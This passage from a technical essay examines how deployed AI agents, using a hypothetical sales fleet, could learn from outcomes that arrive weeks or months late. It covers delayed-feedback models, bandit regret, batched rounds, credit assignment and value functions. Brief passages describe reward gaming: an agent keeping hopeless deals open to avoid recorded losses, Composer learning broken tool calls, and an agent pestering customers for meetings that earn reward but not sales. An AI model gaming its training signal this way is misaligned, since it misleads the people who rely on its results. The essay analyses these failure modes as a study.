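which is 28% after 30 days, 63% after 90 and 95% after 270. Of the 5,000 deals that the agents will eventually win, the company can see about 1,400 after a month. Counting open deals as losses, already a problem with customers who wait for a new budget year, would now put the win rate at 2.8% instead of 10% and mislabel about 3,600 deals.

The error would do less harm if it were proportionally the same for every deal, because the company could still rank its methods correctly. But some methods take longer than others to win a deal. Suppose one opening message wins 10% of deals after a mean of 45 days, and another wins 12% after a mean of 120 days. After 30 days, the first will have won 4.9% of its deals and the second 2.7%. The second doesn't overtake the first in the raw counts until about day 210, so an agent retrained every month would learn to favour quick sales.

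Leaving open deals out of training doesn't solve this. If customers who decide not to buy just stop replying, their deals stay open, so the only finished deals are wins and the agent has no failures to learn from. If the company instead records a loss whenever the agent marks a deal as lost, the agent could learn to keep hopeless deals open for ever, much as Composer learned to make broken tool calls when Cursor discarded them from its training data.

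The standard remedy goes back to Olivier Chapelle, then at the advertising company Criteo, who published *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* in 2014. Criteo needed to predict which clicks on an advertisement would lead to a purchase, but a purchase could follow days or weeks after the click. Chapelle fitted two models together, one for the probability p that a purchase would ever happen and one for the mean delay m if it did. In the sales example, a deal won after d days contributes

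p × (1/m) × e^(−d/m)

to the likelihood, which is the probability of the records that the fitting process tries to make as high as possible. A deal still open after t days contributes

(1 − p) + p × e^(−t/m)

The first term covers customers who will never buy, and the second covers those who will buy but have not yet. The method therefore counts an open deal as neither a win nor a loss. With p at 10% and m at 90 days, a deal still open after 30 days has a 7.4% chance of ending in a sale, and one still open after 180 days has a 1.5% chance. Both p and m can depend on the details of the case, so the method can show that the slower opening message is better before all its deals have closed.

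Chapelle's correction depends on accurate estimates of the delays. If a new version of the agent persuades the same customers to sign sooner, early wins will increase even though the total stays the same. A company that assumed the old delay would conclude that the new version sells more. It can estimate the new delay from the timing of early wins, but it needs many of them, and they provide little information about the slowest customers. The correction lets the company learn something in the first month, but it can't replace the outcomes that haven't arrived.

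### Change in the market during the wait

An importance ratio compares two versions of the agent, so it can't correct for changes in the customers. Even if a company froze its model for the whole quarter, it would learn in April what worked on customers it first contacted in January.

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) distinguishes four ways a deployed agent's situation changes. The agent's own actions can change it: if 10,000 copies offer a discount in the last week of a deal, customers may learn to wait for it. Conditions outside the agent's control also change, as when a competitor cuts its prices. The company may revise its goals, for instance by deciding it wants fewer but larger contracts. And the agent may meet kinds of customers or requests that never came up in training.

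Behdin and colleagues conclude that an agent that still receives a trustworthy reward after deployment should never stop learning. In their successful examples, feedback arrives much faster than it would from a sale. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Lyft's system for assigning drivers to passengers updates its estimates from matching results in real time. They acknowledge that rewards may be sparse, delayed or impossible to observe. They suggest that an agent whose rewards come too late for it to tell which actions earned them might learn from changes in the estimated value of its situation, which requires a good value function.

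In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2024), Botos, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on a changing stream of pictures whose correct labels arrived a set number of steps late. When the task was to identify where a photograph was taken, accuracy was 20.2% with no delay, 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100, so about half the loss came from the first 10 steps. If deployed agents behave similarly, shortening a long delay slightly would help little, and most of the benefit would come from making it very short.

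The size of the loss depended on how the data changed. In a collection of school yearbook portraits, men's appearance changed sharply in the 1970s. Every classifier got worse, but the one with immediate labels soon recovered, while those with delayed labels lost more accuracy and took longer to recover. Extra computation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Botos and colleagues also tried 12 existing methods that use the newest pictures without their labels, and with equal computation none did better than training on the late labels.

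Choosing which old examples to train on did help. The method trains on the labelled pictures that most resemble the newest unlabelled ones. The sales company could do the same in April by giving more weight to finished deals whose customers resemble those now making contact. This would work if the kinds of customers had changed. But if the same kind of customer now responds differently because a competitor is cheaper, the old deals would still mislead the agent.

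### Replacement of the model itself

The company may also replace its model before the results arrive. Behdin and colleagues note that most providers of large language models release new ones every few months. In 2026 data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the median leading model stayed in the lead for about seven weeks. A 90-day deal lasts almost 13 weeks, so a company that always used the leading model would typically switch before the deals opened by the old one had closed. Many companies stay with one supplier or wait before upgrading, so they switch less often than the leading model changes.

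Replacing the model is a much bigger change than updating it. The weights that the company adjusted in the old model do not fit a new one with a different structure, so the company has to repeat the training. Importance ratios are also of little use. The new model may divide text into different tokens, and it may give almost no probability to the exact messages that the old one wrote, which would make nearly every ratio close to zero. Some of the lessons will be unnecessary because the new model does not make the mistakes they corrected.

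The company can still use its records of which customers bought and what they objected to, either to test the new model or to write better instructions for it. Even the instructions may need revising. Malde points out that developers also keep changing the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, and that changing either the model or the harness affects how the other performs. If the new model sells better in July than the old one did, the company will have to work out how much of the gain came from the January deals and how much from the new model.

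## What many copies can learn at once and what must happen in sequence

A company that gets results four times a year, and may replace its model in between, needs to learn as much as possible from each round. The sales company has the advantage of 50,000 deals per round. Running them side by side can replace much of the trial and error that one salesperson would do over a career. Extra copies of the agent help most when the company only has to pick the best of several methods it already has, and much less when the agent cannot practise one step of the work until it has learned the step before.

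### Picking the best of a fixed list

The simplest version of the problem is a bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player repeatedly chooses among several machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player's regret is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best machine every time:

regret = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

T is the number of plays, μ* is the average payout of the best machine, and μ₁ to μ_T are the average payouts of the machines the player chose. For the sales company, the machines might be two opening messages, one that wins 10% of deals and one that wins 12%. Each deal that starts with the weaker message loses 0.02 of a sale on average. If the company used both equally for a year and never looked at the results, it would lose 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 sales.

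Delay makes regret worse because the player keeps choosing bad machines while waiting to find out that they are bad. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much worse. In stochastic problems, where each machine has a fixed payout rate, delay adds a cost to the regret instead of multiplying it:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

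Δᵢ is the gap between machine i and the best one, and Gᵢ is the largest number of machine i's results that the player is expected to be waiting for at any one time. The sales company never waits for more than 50,000 results, so with a gap of 0.02 it loses at most 1,000 sales to the delay. That total would still be at most 1,000 after ten years and two million deals.

In the proof, the company runs an ordinary learning algorithm, designed for immediate feedback, and keeps a separate pile of results for each opening message. When the algorithm selects a message, the company gives it a result from that message's pile. If the pile is empty, the company keeps using that message with real customers until a result comes in. The algorithm then learns exactly as it would without a delay, because results for the same message are interchangeable. The only extra losses come from the deals the company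 opens while it waits.

This argument holds only if the results for a given message are interchangeable. Each message must have a fixed chance of success, so a competitor's price cut in March would break the argument. The delay before a result arrives must also be independent of the result, which isn't true of real sales if wins come in sooner than losses.

Joulani and colleagues also studied adversarial problems, which have no fixed payout rates and in which the results may follow the worst possible pattern for the learner. Regret here means the loss compared with the best single choice in hindsight. Their method for this case runs d + 1 separate learners in rotation, where d is the delay measured in decisions, so that each learner has its last result before it has to choose again. If one learner without delay has a regret of √T, the d + 1 learners together have

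(d + 1) × √(T / (d + 1)) = √((d + 1) × T)

A delay of 99 decisions therefore multiplies the regret by ten. Joulani and colleagues believed that this was qualitatively right but could not prove that no bandit method would do better. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (2016) later proved a lower bound that also grows with the square root of the delay. As *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) recounts, an early bound multiplied the delay by the number of options, and later work showed that the two contribute separately. Zimmert and Seldin (2019), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays*, gave a method whose regret is at most on the order of

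√(K × T) + √(D × log K)

where K is the number of options and D is the sum of all the delays. This matches the best possible result up to a constant factor, and the company would not need to know the delays in advance.

With two opening messages, 200,000 deals and each result delayed by 50,000 deals, the first term is about 630 and the second about 83,000. These figures leave out constants, but the delay term is clearly much larger. If customers' tastes changed unpredictably every quarter, each quarter's results would be out of date when they arrived. Real markets are somewhere between the two cases. The company doesn't have to decide in advance which case it faces, because *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) describes a single method with strong guarantees for both. The guarantee for the stochastic case requires a fixed delay.

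### How much four rounds can achieve

The sales company gets its results in quarterly batches. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied this case with clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat a group of patients together and use the results to plan the next group. With two options and M rounds, they found that the worst-case regret grows roughly as

T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

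This table gives the result for the company's 200,000 deals a year, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Rounds in the year | Power of T | Approximate regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3,400 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 1,070 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 670 |
| Unlimited | 1/2 | 450 |

Almost all the benefit comes from the second round, which is the first one that can use any results. With four rounds, the regret is only about 1.5 times what it would be if the company learned each result immediately. The figures are useful for comparing rows but not for predicting actual losses, because they assume the worst possible gap between the two options. For example, a company that wins 20,000 deals a year cannot lose 200,000.

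In the method behind these figures, the company uses both options equally often until one is clearly better at the end of a round, then uses that one for the rest of the year. If neither is clearly better before the last round, it picks the one with the higher average. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extends this to any number of options K by dropping the clearly inferior ones after each round. The regret grows with √K, so comparing 100 opening messages instead of two would multiply it by about seven.

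The rounds in this method differ greatly in size. For four rounds, the formula puts the decision points after roughly 670, 17,000 and 89,000 deals. The first round is very small because the company knows least at the start, and half of the deals go to the worse option. At five deals per copy, the company would use about 130 copies in the first quarter, 3,300 in the second, 14,000 in the third and 22,000 in the fourth. A company launching a new product could grow this way, but one that already has 10,000 copies at work has to choose an option for all 50,000 customers in January.

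Equal rounds do much worse in theory. Perchet and colleagues showed that the regret from equal rounds is on the order of T × Δ / M, which is the size of one round times the gap between the options. For messages that win 10% and 12%, the company would lose 500 sales by splitting the first quarter evenly and using the better message from then on. That is a quarter of the 2,000 it would lose by never learning. Adding more rounds after the first quarter would not reduce the loss, because all of it occurs before the company sees any results. Gao and colleagues proved that choosing each round's size after seeing the previous round's results, rather than in advance, hardly helps.

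By some standards, a few rounds are not enough. When one option is much better than the others, a company with immediate feedback would notice quickly and lose very little, which is harder for a company with few rounds to match. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that a number of rounds proportional to log T is enough to match those losses up to a constant factor, and Gao and colleagues showed that the number can't be much smaller. For T = 200,000, the natural logarithm is about 12, and 12 quarterly rounds would take three years.

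Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that checked patients for sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. The study would take 18 months with their round sizes, while UCB2, a standard bandit algorithm, could need as many as 56 rounds, or 28 years. UCB2 usually had somewhat lower regret in their simulations, but five well-chosen rounds sometimes did better than UCB2 did with about 50.

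### Steps the agent cannot practise yet

Bandit theory assumes that the company can try every option on the first day, which an agent learning a long task often can't do. Suppose the sales agent has to learn to sell a complicated product, and each sale has twelve stages, such as getting a reply, arranging a meeting and negotiating with the customer's lawyers. At first the agent gets one customer in ten through each stage, and it needs about 500 attempts at a stage to learn to get nearly everyone through.

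In the first quarter, 50,000 customers enter the first stage, 5,000 reach the second, 500 reach the third and only 50 reach the fourth, which is too few to learn from. The agent therefore learns the first three stages. In the second quarter, nearly all 50,000 customers reach the fourth stage, and the agent learns three more. At that rate it needs four quarters to learn all twelve stages. With ten times as many copies it would learn four stages a quarter and need three quarters, and with a thousand times as many it would still need two.

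Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some tasks have this structure whatever the learning method. They counted how many times a developer must deploy a new policy and collect a large batch of data before finding a policy close to the best. They had in mind recommendation systems, educational software and healthcare, where an organisation can gather data from many people quickly but must test each new policy before using it.

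Their analysis covers tasks with H steps in which d numeric features describe each combination of situation and action. Each deployment collects N attempts at the whole task. In the hardest such tasks, the number of deployments is at least on the order of

H / ⌈log_d(N × H)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The number of attempts appears only inside a logarithm, so collecting more data reduces the number of deployments very slowly. For a task with 100 steps and ten features, 50,000 attempts per deployment give a minimum of about 14 deployments, leaving out constants. With 50 million attempts per deployment, the minimum is still 10. At one deployment a quarter, a thousand times as many copies would save about a year out of three and a half.

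This is because, as in the twelve-stage sale, an agent that hasn't learned the early steps rarely gets to the later ones, so each deployment extends the part of the task it knows by only a few steps. Huang and colleagues give the example of a long medical treatment. If an early stage doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, and doctors then have too few patients to learn how to manage the next stage. Similarly, in Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone.

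The number of deployments also depends on whether the copies behave differently from each other. If every copy follows the same deterministic policy, and so does the same thing in the same situation, the minimum rises to the order of d × H, or 1,000 deployments in this example. Huang and colleagues explain that such a policy explores only about one new direction per deployment, however many copies run it. A mixture of policies can explore many at once. They also found algorithms that come close to both minimums, so the large difference between the minimums is real.

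These are worst-case results, and a real company may be able to avoid them. Huang and colleagues note that the minimum can fall if attempts begin from a wide range of situations, or if every situation is reachable within a few steps. In the sales example, human salespeople could hand over deals at all twelve stages, so the agent could practise the lawyers' negotiation in its first quarter. A language model also starts with some knowledge of how people negotiate contracts, so it may get through more than one customer in ten before any training. But some situations arise only from what the agent did earlier. For example, people can't hand over a half-finished product launch run in a way that nobody has tried.

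### Why more data per update stops helping

Even when an agent can practise every part of a task from the start, training has to proceed one update at a time. A larger batch of attempts gives a more accurate direction in which to move the weights, but once the direction is accurate enough, more attempts barely improve the update. One very large update can't replace a series of smaller ones, because the best direction changes as the weights change. The system has to collect new attempts or recalculate the direction before each new update.

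*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes the trade-off with one equation:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates needed to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the total number of examples used in those updates. S_min is the number of updates needed with batches of unlimited size. E_min is the number of examples needed with very small batches, which use each example most efficiently. As S approaches S_min, E grows without limit. Adding copies can't reduce the number of updates below S_min.

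Since E is the batch size B times the number of updates, the equation can be rearranged to

S = S_min + E_min / B

Extra copies shrink only the second term. Suppose, for illustration, that the sales agent needs at least 10 updates and at least a million deals to reach some target, and that the company makes one update a quarter. With 10,000 copies and 50,000 deals per update, it needs 10 + 20 = 30 quarters, or seven and a half years. With 100,000 copies it needs 12 quarters, which saves four and a half years. With a million copies it needs slightly over 10, which saves less than six months more.

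The point at which extra data start to lose their value is the critical batch size, E_min / S_min, which in this example is 100,000 deals. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. The paper's authors found that they could predict it to within an order of magnitude from the gradient noise scale:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the average direction over all examples, and tr(Σ) measures how much the directions from individual examples vary around it. A small batch is enough when these directions are nearly the same, but training benefits from a large one when they vary widely. Across the tasks in the study, the critical batch size ranged from 20, for a simple image model, to more than 10 million. It can also change a lot during a single training run.

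The sales agent's critical batch size would probably be large. Nine in ten deals fail, many for reasons unrelated to the agent, so one deal gives very little information about how to change the weights. This favours a company with many copies. But the 2018 study measured mostly image models, language models and games, and for its most complex game, a five-a-side version of Dota, it gave only a lower bound. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) argues that the noise-scale estimate depends on strong assumptions, and instead uses short additional training runs to measure the critical batch size of language models. Neither study measured language-model agents learning from delayed real-world outcomes, so there is no good basis for estimating S_min for such an agent.

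A company can also make several updates from one quarter's deals before the data become too stale, so it doesn't have to wait a quarter for each update. If the sales agent could be updated five times on each quarter's data, ten updates would require only two quarters of data, though the later updates in each quarter would probably achieve less than the first.

### Thirty-six thousand reactions in six rounds

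In the clearest published example of an AI system learning from many parallel trials in a few rounds, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots mix liquids, incubate them and measure the results. The task was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up cells instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures for each round using the results of earlier rounds.

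According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates in six rounds over six months. The best mixture produced a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It also produced 27% more protein per litre.

Smith, Wong and colleagues report the rounds separately in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, and their counts for the six rounds add up to somewhat less than OpenAI's total. They also describe what people changed along the way.

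| Round | Plates | Mixtures tested | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results; staff adjusted several stock solutions |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 used results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff began adding chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract; GPT-5 got web access, analysis tools and the paper with the previous record |
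| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar approach to round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new scoring method for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

Testing all 36,000 mixtures in one round might have saved the laboratory several months, and it would have explored the original ingredients very thoroughly, but it would have missed improvements made along the way. Several ingredients of the best mixtures were among more than 20 that GPT-5 suggested during the work, and staff had to buy these before anyone could test them. The cell extract also improved halfway through.

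The biggest gain came in round 4, when GPT-5 received better materials, better tools and a paper describing the record it was trying to beat, so the gains from round to round don't measure what it learned from its own results. Smith and colleagues optimised for only one protein. When they tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, it produced six in amounts large enough to see with a standard test.

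The unavoidable wait may take up only a small part of a cycle. Most reactions incubated for about 20 hours, while a round took a month on average, so incubation accounted for roughly 3% of the time. The rest went on preparing materials, running dozens of plates through shared machines, fixing problems and designing the next round. The last three rounds took only two months in total. A laboratory with this kind of delay can still speed up a great deal, unlike the sales company, which spends nearly all of its cycle waiting for customers.

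### When another copy adds little

In the protein experiments, each mixture appeared four times on a plate because liquid-handling errors made identical mixtures give different results. At first the results varied so much that staff changed the stock solutions to make the robots more accurate. Repetition helps up to a point, but random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. For example, a company needs four times as many deals to halve the uncertainty in its estimate of a message's win rate.

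Copies of a language model may also repeat each other without anyone intending it. All 10,000 sales agents have the same weights, so they tend to write similar messages to similar customers. Suppose they use an unusual opening in one deal out of 10,000. In a quarter's 50,000 deals, they will try it about five times and, at a 10% win rate, will probably make no more than one sale with it. Doubling the number of agents would mostly produce more of the usual openings. The company would learn more by dividing the agents into 100 groups with different instructions. Each approach would then get 500 deals and about 50 sales, enough to identify the very good and very bad ones.

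Testing diverse instructions will lose the company some sales, because some of the instructions will be worse than the current ones. The bandit formulas describe the same trade-off. The protein researchers could explore so widely because they wanted one good mixture at the end and lost little when a test mixture failed, whereas every failed sales experiment loses the company a customer.

Dwarkesh Patel expects diminishing returns from extra copies even if they all do different work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) imagines a fleet of AI consultants in which the first thousand each learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand learn less. He doubts that the millionth would often see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggests that improvement might follow a power law in the number of deployed copies, as it does with computing power when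 developers train language models. This is one of his reasons for thinking that the first company to build AI systems that learn continually would not gain a runaway lead over its competitors.

Patel offers this as a guess and gives no exponent. If the agent's error rate fell in proportion to n^(−0.1), where n is the number of copies, going from one copy to a thousand would halve it, and going from a thousand to a million would halve it again. The second halving might be worth a lot of money, but the company would need 999,000 more copies and enough work for all of them.

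Adding copies can still help a large fleet learn about rare problems. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual problem in sales, such as a customer going bankrupt during negotiations, and each occurs in one deal out of 100,000, so that together they affect about 1% of deals. In a quarter, the fleet of 10,000 copies would encounter about 39% of these kinds at least once, while a fleet of 100,000 would encounter more than 99%. For these problems, adding copies saves time, because the smaller fleet would need ten quarters to handle as many deals.

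Patel is probably right that the last copies add little in work where unusual problems are few or mistakes on them do little harm. Where such problems are numerous and mistakes on each one are serious, as may be true in medicine or research, a company could keep learning from a very large fleet. But meeting a problem once is often not enough to learn how to handle it. If the agent mentions the wrong country's tax rules, a single complaint reveals the mistake. But if it offers a nearly bankrupt customer a smaller contract and the customer refuses, the fleet learns almost nothing from that one refusal about whether the offer was a good idea. It will have to try the offer with several such customers, each of whom may take another 90 days to decide.

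## Tracing a late outcome back to the decisions that caused it

The nearly bankrupt customer's refusal also comes after the agent may have written forty messages over 90 days. Any of them could have lost the sale, but the company learns only that the deal failed.

### One result for forty messages

GRPO and similar training methods handle this by averaging over many attempts. They belong to a family called policy-gradient methods. When the only reward comes at the end, their estimate of how to change the weights after one deal is

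ĝ = (G − b) × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T)]

For the sales agent, G is 1 for a sale and 0 for a refusal, the baseline b is the average result, 0.1, and T is the number of messages. After a sale, all forty messages therefore get a weight of +0.9, even a message that nearly drove the customer away. After a refusal, they all get a weight of −0.1, even the best message.

Over many deals, these mistakes largely cancel. In a quarter, 5,000 sales push upwards with a total weight of 4,500, and 45,000 refusals push downwards with the same total weight. A message that makes no difference appears in about the same share of sales and refusals, so its pushes add up to roughly zero. A message that helps appears in a larger share of sales than of refusals, so it gets a net push upwards.

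The cancellation is never exact, and the remaining error grows as deals get longer. Suppose the agent picks between two phrasings equally often at each decision, and only one of these choices matters, with one phrasing winning 9% of deals and the other 11%. Over 50,000 deals, the measured difference between two phrasings has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points, so a two-point effect is easy to detect if you know which choice to test. The training algorithm isn't given this information. If there are 1,000 such choices, about 45 of the irrelevant ones will differ by more than two standard errors by chance, and the update will respond to those differences too.

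The random parts of the T terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add and the combined noise grows with √T. In this example, the noise is about 0.8 percentage points for ten decisions and 8.5 for a thousand, while the real effect stays at two percentage points. With ten times as many decisions, the company needs ten times as many deals to get an equally clear update. Longer tasks therefore also raise the gradient noise scale, which makes it worth running more copies.

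### How much information a sale carries

Information theory puts a ceiling on what one result can teach. A yes-or-no result that comes out "yes" with probability p carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, when p is one half. At a 10% win rate it is 0.47 bits: a sale is a surprise worth 3.3 bits, but a refusal is worth only 0.15. One copy of the sales agent therefore gets at most 2.3 bits a quarter from its five results. The whole fleet gets about 23,450 bits, or just under three kilobytes, which is about a page of plain text.

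Very little of that information is about the agent's own choices. In the example with phrasings that win 9% and 11% of the time, the choice of phrasing accounts for only 0.0008 of the 0.47 bits. The rest comes from everything else that affects a sale, including causes outside the agent's control.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes a similar calculation for simulated RL, comparing it with pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In pre-training, each token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 once the model predicts well. In RL on a hard mathematics problem, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets a single result, which provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses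 that one attempt needs about a million tokens. By this estimate, RL offers between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pre-training does. Ord also quotes the writer Steve Newman, who noted that an agent learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit a month.

Ord notes that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less from either method. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, and much internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use. Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits breadth, so that RL can make a model very good at the tasks developers choose but will produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with larger pre-training runs.

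Ord's reasoning makes it hard to explain why RL works so well on language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay by a researcher who at first accepted that reasoning, points out that RL often produces large gains in as few as ten updates, which pre-training cannot do. The essay also reports that RL works better than training a model to copy its own successful attempts, even though copying provides more information, with a signal on every token. Its explanation is that nearly all the information in pre-training concerns the wrong goal. Predicting a word in the middle of a solution has little to do with whether the solution is right, whereas the single bit from RL is entirely about success.

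The essay cites no experiment for this comparison, and its author calls it speculative. He also accepts much of Ord's argument. RL still has very few bits to work with, so it succeeds only where the model is already close to the behaviour developers want. Earlier RL agents, which had to learn everything from rewards, needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games. On this view, three kilobytes a quarter might be enough to adapt a competent language model to one company's customers, but far too little to teach an agent to sell from scratch.

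The essay's argument is weaker for a sale than for a mathematics problem. A checker's verdict on a proof depends only on the proof, but a customer's decision also depends on budgets, rivals and timing, so that one bit is a noisy measure of how well the agent sold. Ord's unit, information per hour of computing, also fits the sales agent badly, because a company can buy more computing. The agent is limited by the information it gets per day of waiting, which is about 260 bits across all 10,000 copies.

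### Estimating the result before it arrives

An experienced salesperson does not wait for the signature to know that a deal is going well. In RL, a value function V(s) does the same job by predicting the reward still to come from situation s. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, compares this estimate before and after each step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is any reward received during the step, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 on later rewards. The error δ is positive when things have turned out better than expected. The algorithm adds α × δ to V(s), which moves the old estimate a little way towards the new one. It also uses δ in place of G − b to make the actions that led to the improvement more likely.

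Suppose a deal has three stages: an opening conversation, a series of meetings, and a contract negotiation. Half of all customers agree to a meeting, two fifths of those ask for a contract, and half of those sign. The chance of a sale is then 0.10 at the start, 0.20 once the customer agrees to a meeting, and 0.50 once they ask for a contract. With γ = 1, a successful deal looks like this:

| Day | Event | V(s) before | r + V(s′) after | Error δ |
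|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Customer agrees to a meeting | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 50 | Customer asks for a contract | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 90 | Customer signs | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 |

The errors add up to 0.90, the same weight that the policy gradient gave each of the forty messages. TD learning divides the 0.90 among the stages instead of applying all of it to every message. If the customer refuses on day 90, the last error is −0.50 and the total is −0.10. TD learning still gives +0.30 to the messages that led to the contract request, because those messages worked, and assigns the −0.50 to the negotiation.

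The company also learns sooner and from fewer deals. It can reward the messages that led to the contract request on day 50 without waiting for the signature. For example, a new opening message might raise the share of customers who agree to a meeting from 50% to 60%, and so raise the win rate from 10% to 12%. Final results have a variance of 0.09, but the error on day 20 is either +0.10 or −0.10, so its variance is only 0.01. The company can therefore detect the same improvement 70 days earlier and with about a ninth of the deals, if the extra meetings are as likely to lead to a sale as the usual ones. If the new message gets meetings by pestering people who will never buy, the agent will be rewarded for meetings that don't lead to sales.

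### Goals that take ten years

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel asked how an AI system could learn to build a company when the payoff might come once in ten years. Sutton answered that reinforcement learning researchers understand this problem very well, and that temporal-difference (TD) learning is the basis for solving it. A chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that rise in confidence immediately reinforces the move. Progress on a startup should reinforce the steps that led to it in the same way.

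Patel doubted that this would convey enough information, since a person in a new job learns a great deal about clients and colleagues. Sutton replied that, besides learning from reward, the agent should build a model of what follows from its actions, and that everything it observes can help correct that model. This answers part of Ord's argument. The outcome of a deal gives the sales agent at most one bit, but the agent also sees about forty replies from the customer, all of which it could learn to predict. It would still need the reward to learn which replies are worth having.

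Later that year, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel discussed value functions with Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI. Sutskever pointed out that, with current RL, a model attempting a long task learns nothing until it has finished. He said a value function could identify an unpromising approach after a thousand steps and penalise the decision to try it. Patel objected that DeepSeek had found it hard to predict success from half-finished reasoning. Sutskever thought the objection showed a lack of faith in deep learning, and he expected developers to use value functions in future.

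Value functions have not helped language models much so far. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that developers have tried them and that GRPO-style methods do better. But that experience comes from tasks that a computer can repeat at will. Sutskever himself remarked that anything people do with a value function they can also do without one, only more slowly. Slower learning in mathematics means spending more on computing, while the sales agent has to wait more quarters. A mediocre value function may therefore be worth having for the sales agent, even if it is a waste of effort in mathematics.

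With either answer, the agent still has to learn the estimate from real outcomes. If the sales company starts with V at zero for every stage, a contract request on 20 February produces an error of zero, because the estimates before and after it are both zero. The first useful errors come with the first signatures around 1 April, and at first they raise only the estimate for the contract stage. The company can then run the algorithm repeatedly over its stored records to raise the estimates for the meetings and then for the opening. After that, the agent can learn something from new customers within 20 days, which it could not do with the January customers.

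A chess program learns its value function from an enormous number of finished games. Nobody has a comparable record of finished startups, and those that ended ten years ago began in a different market. A language model might not have to start from zero, because it was trained on text about thousands of companies and can judge that a signed contract is a good sign. But nobody can know how accurate such judgements are in a new kind of business until some of those businesses have succeeded or failed. The value assigned to an event can also go out of date. If customers start asking three suppliers for a contract at once, a request is no longer worth 0.50, and the company will discover this only as those negotiations end.

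### What the theory guarantees

Researchers have worked out how many attempts a learner needs if it sees only the total reward at the end. Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), give an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of attempts on the order of

C × H³ / ε²

leaving out logarithms. H is the number of steps in an attempt. C measures how hard it is to cover the situations that matter, and is low if a single policy can reach most of them. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the guarantee by eight, and asking for half the error multiplies it by four.

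This is encouraging because the guarantee does not grow exponentially with H, even though the number of possible sequences of actions does. The guarantee requires that the learner's family of functions contain the true value function and be able to express the result of passing any of its estimates back one step. If every action has a fixed consequence, Chen and colleagues can drop the second condition and use a simpler algorithm. They get similar guarantees when the learner is only told which of two attempts was better.

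They also prove that some tasks take far more attempts to learn from the final total than from a reward at each step. Their example has only two steps, with rewards that depend on d hidden numbers. A learner that sees both rewards needs on the order of d²/ε² attempts, while the number needed by one that sees only their sum grows exponentially with d.

A hypothetical contract with two payments shows how much their total can hide. Suppose the customer has a secret preference on each of 20 yes-or-no terms. Each term the agent gets right raises the first payment by $1 and lowers the second by $1, but if all 20 are right, the second payment does not fall at all. An agent that sees the first payment can change one term at a time and find the best contract in about 21 attempts. An agent that sees only the total gets the same figure for all but one of the 1,048,576 possible contracts.

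Few real tasks are as perverse as this, but offsetting effects are common in business. For example, a discount can bring in a customer now and lower the price at renewal. Chen and colleagues count attempts rather than days, so their results don't show how many attempts a company could run at the same time.

### Getting the delay wrong

All these methods assume that the learner knows which actions belong to which result. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) simulated an organisation that had to divide its resources between activities and learn from the results. They tested several learning procedures, some much more sophisticated than others, and a mistaken belief about the delay seriously impaired learning with all of them.

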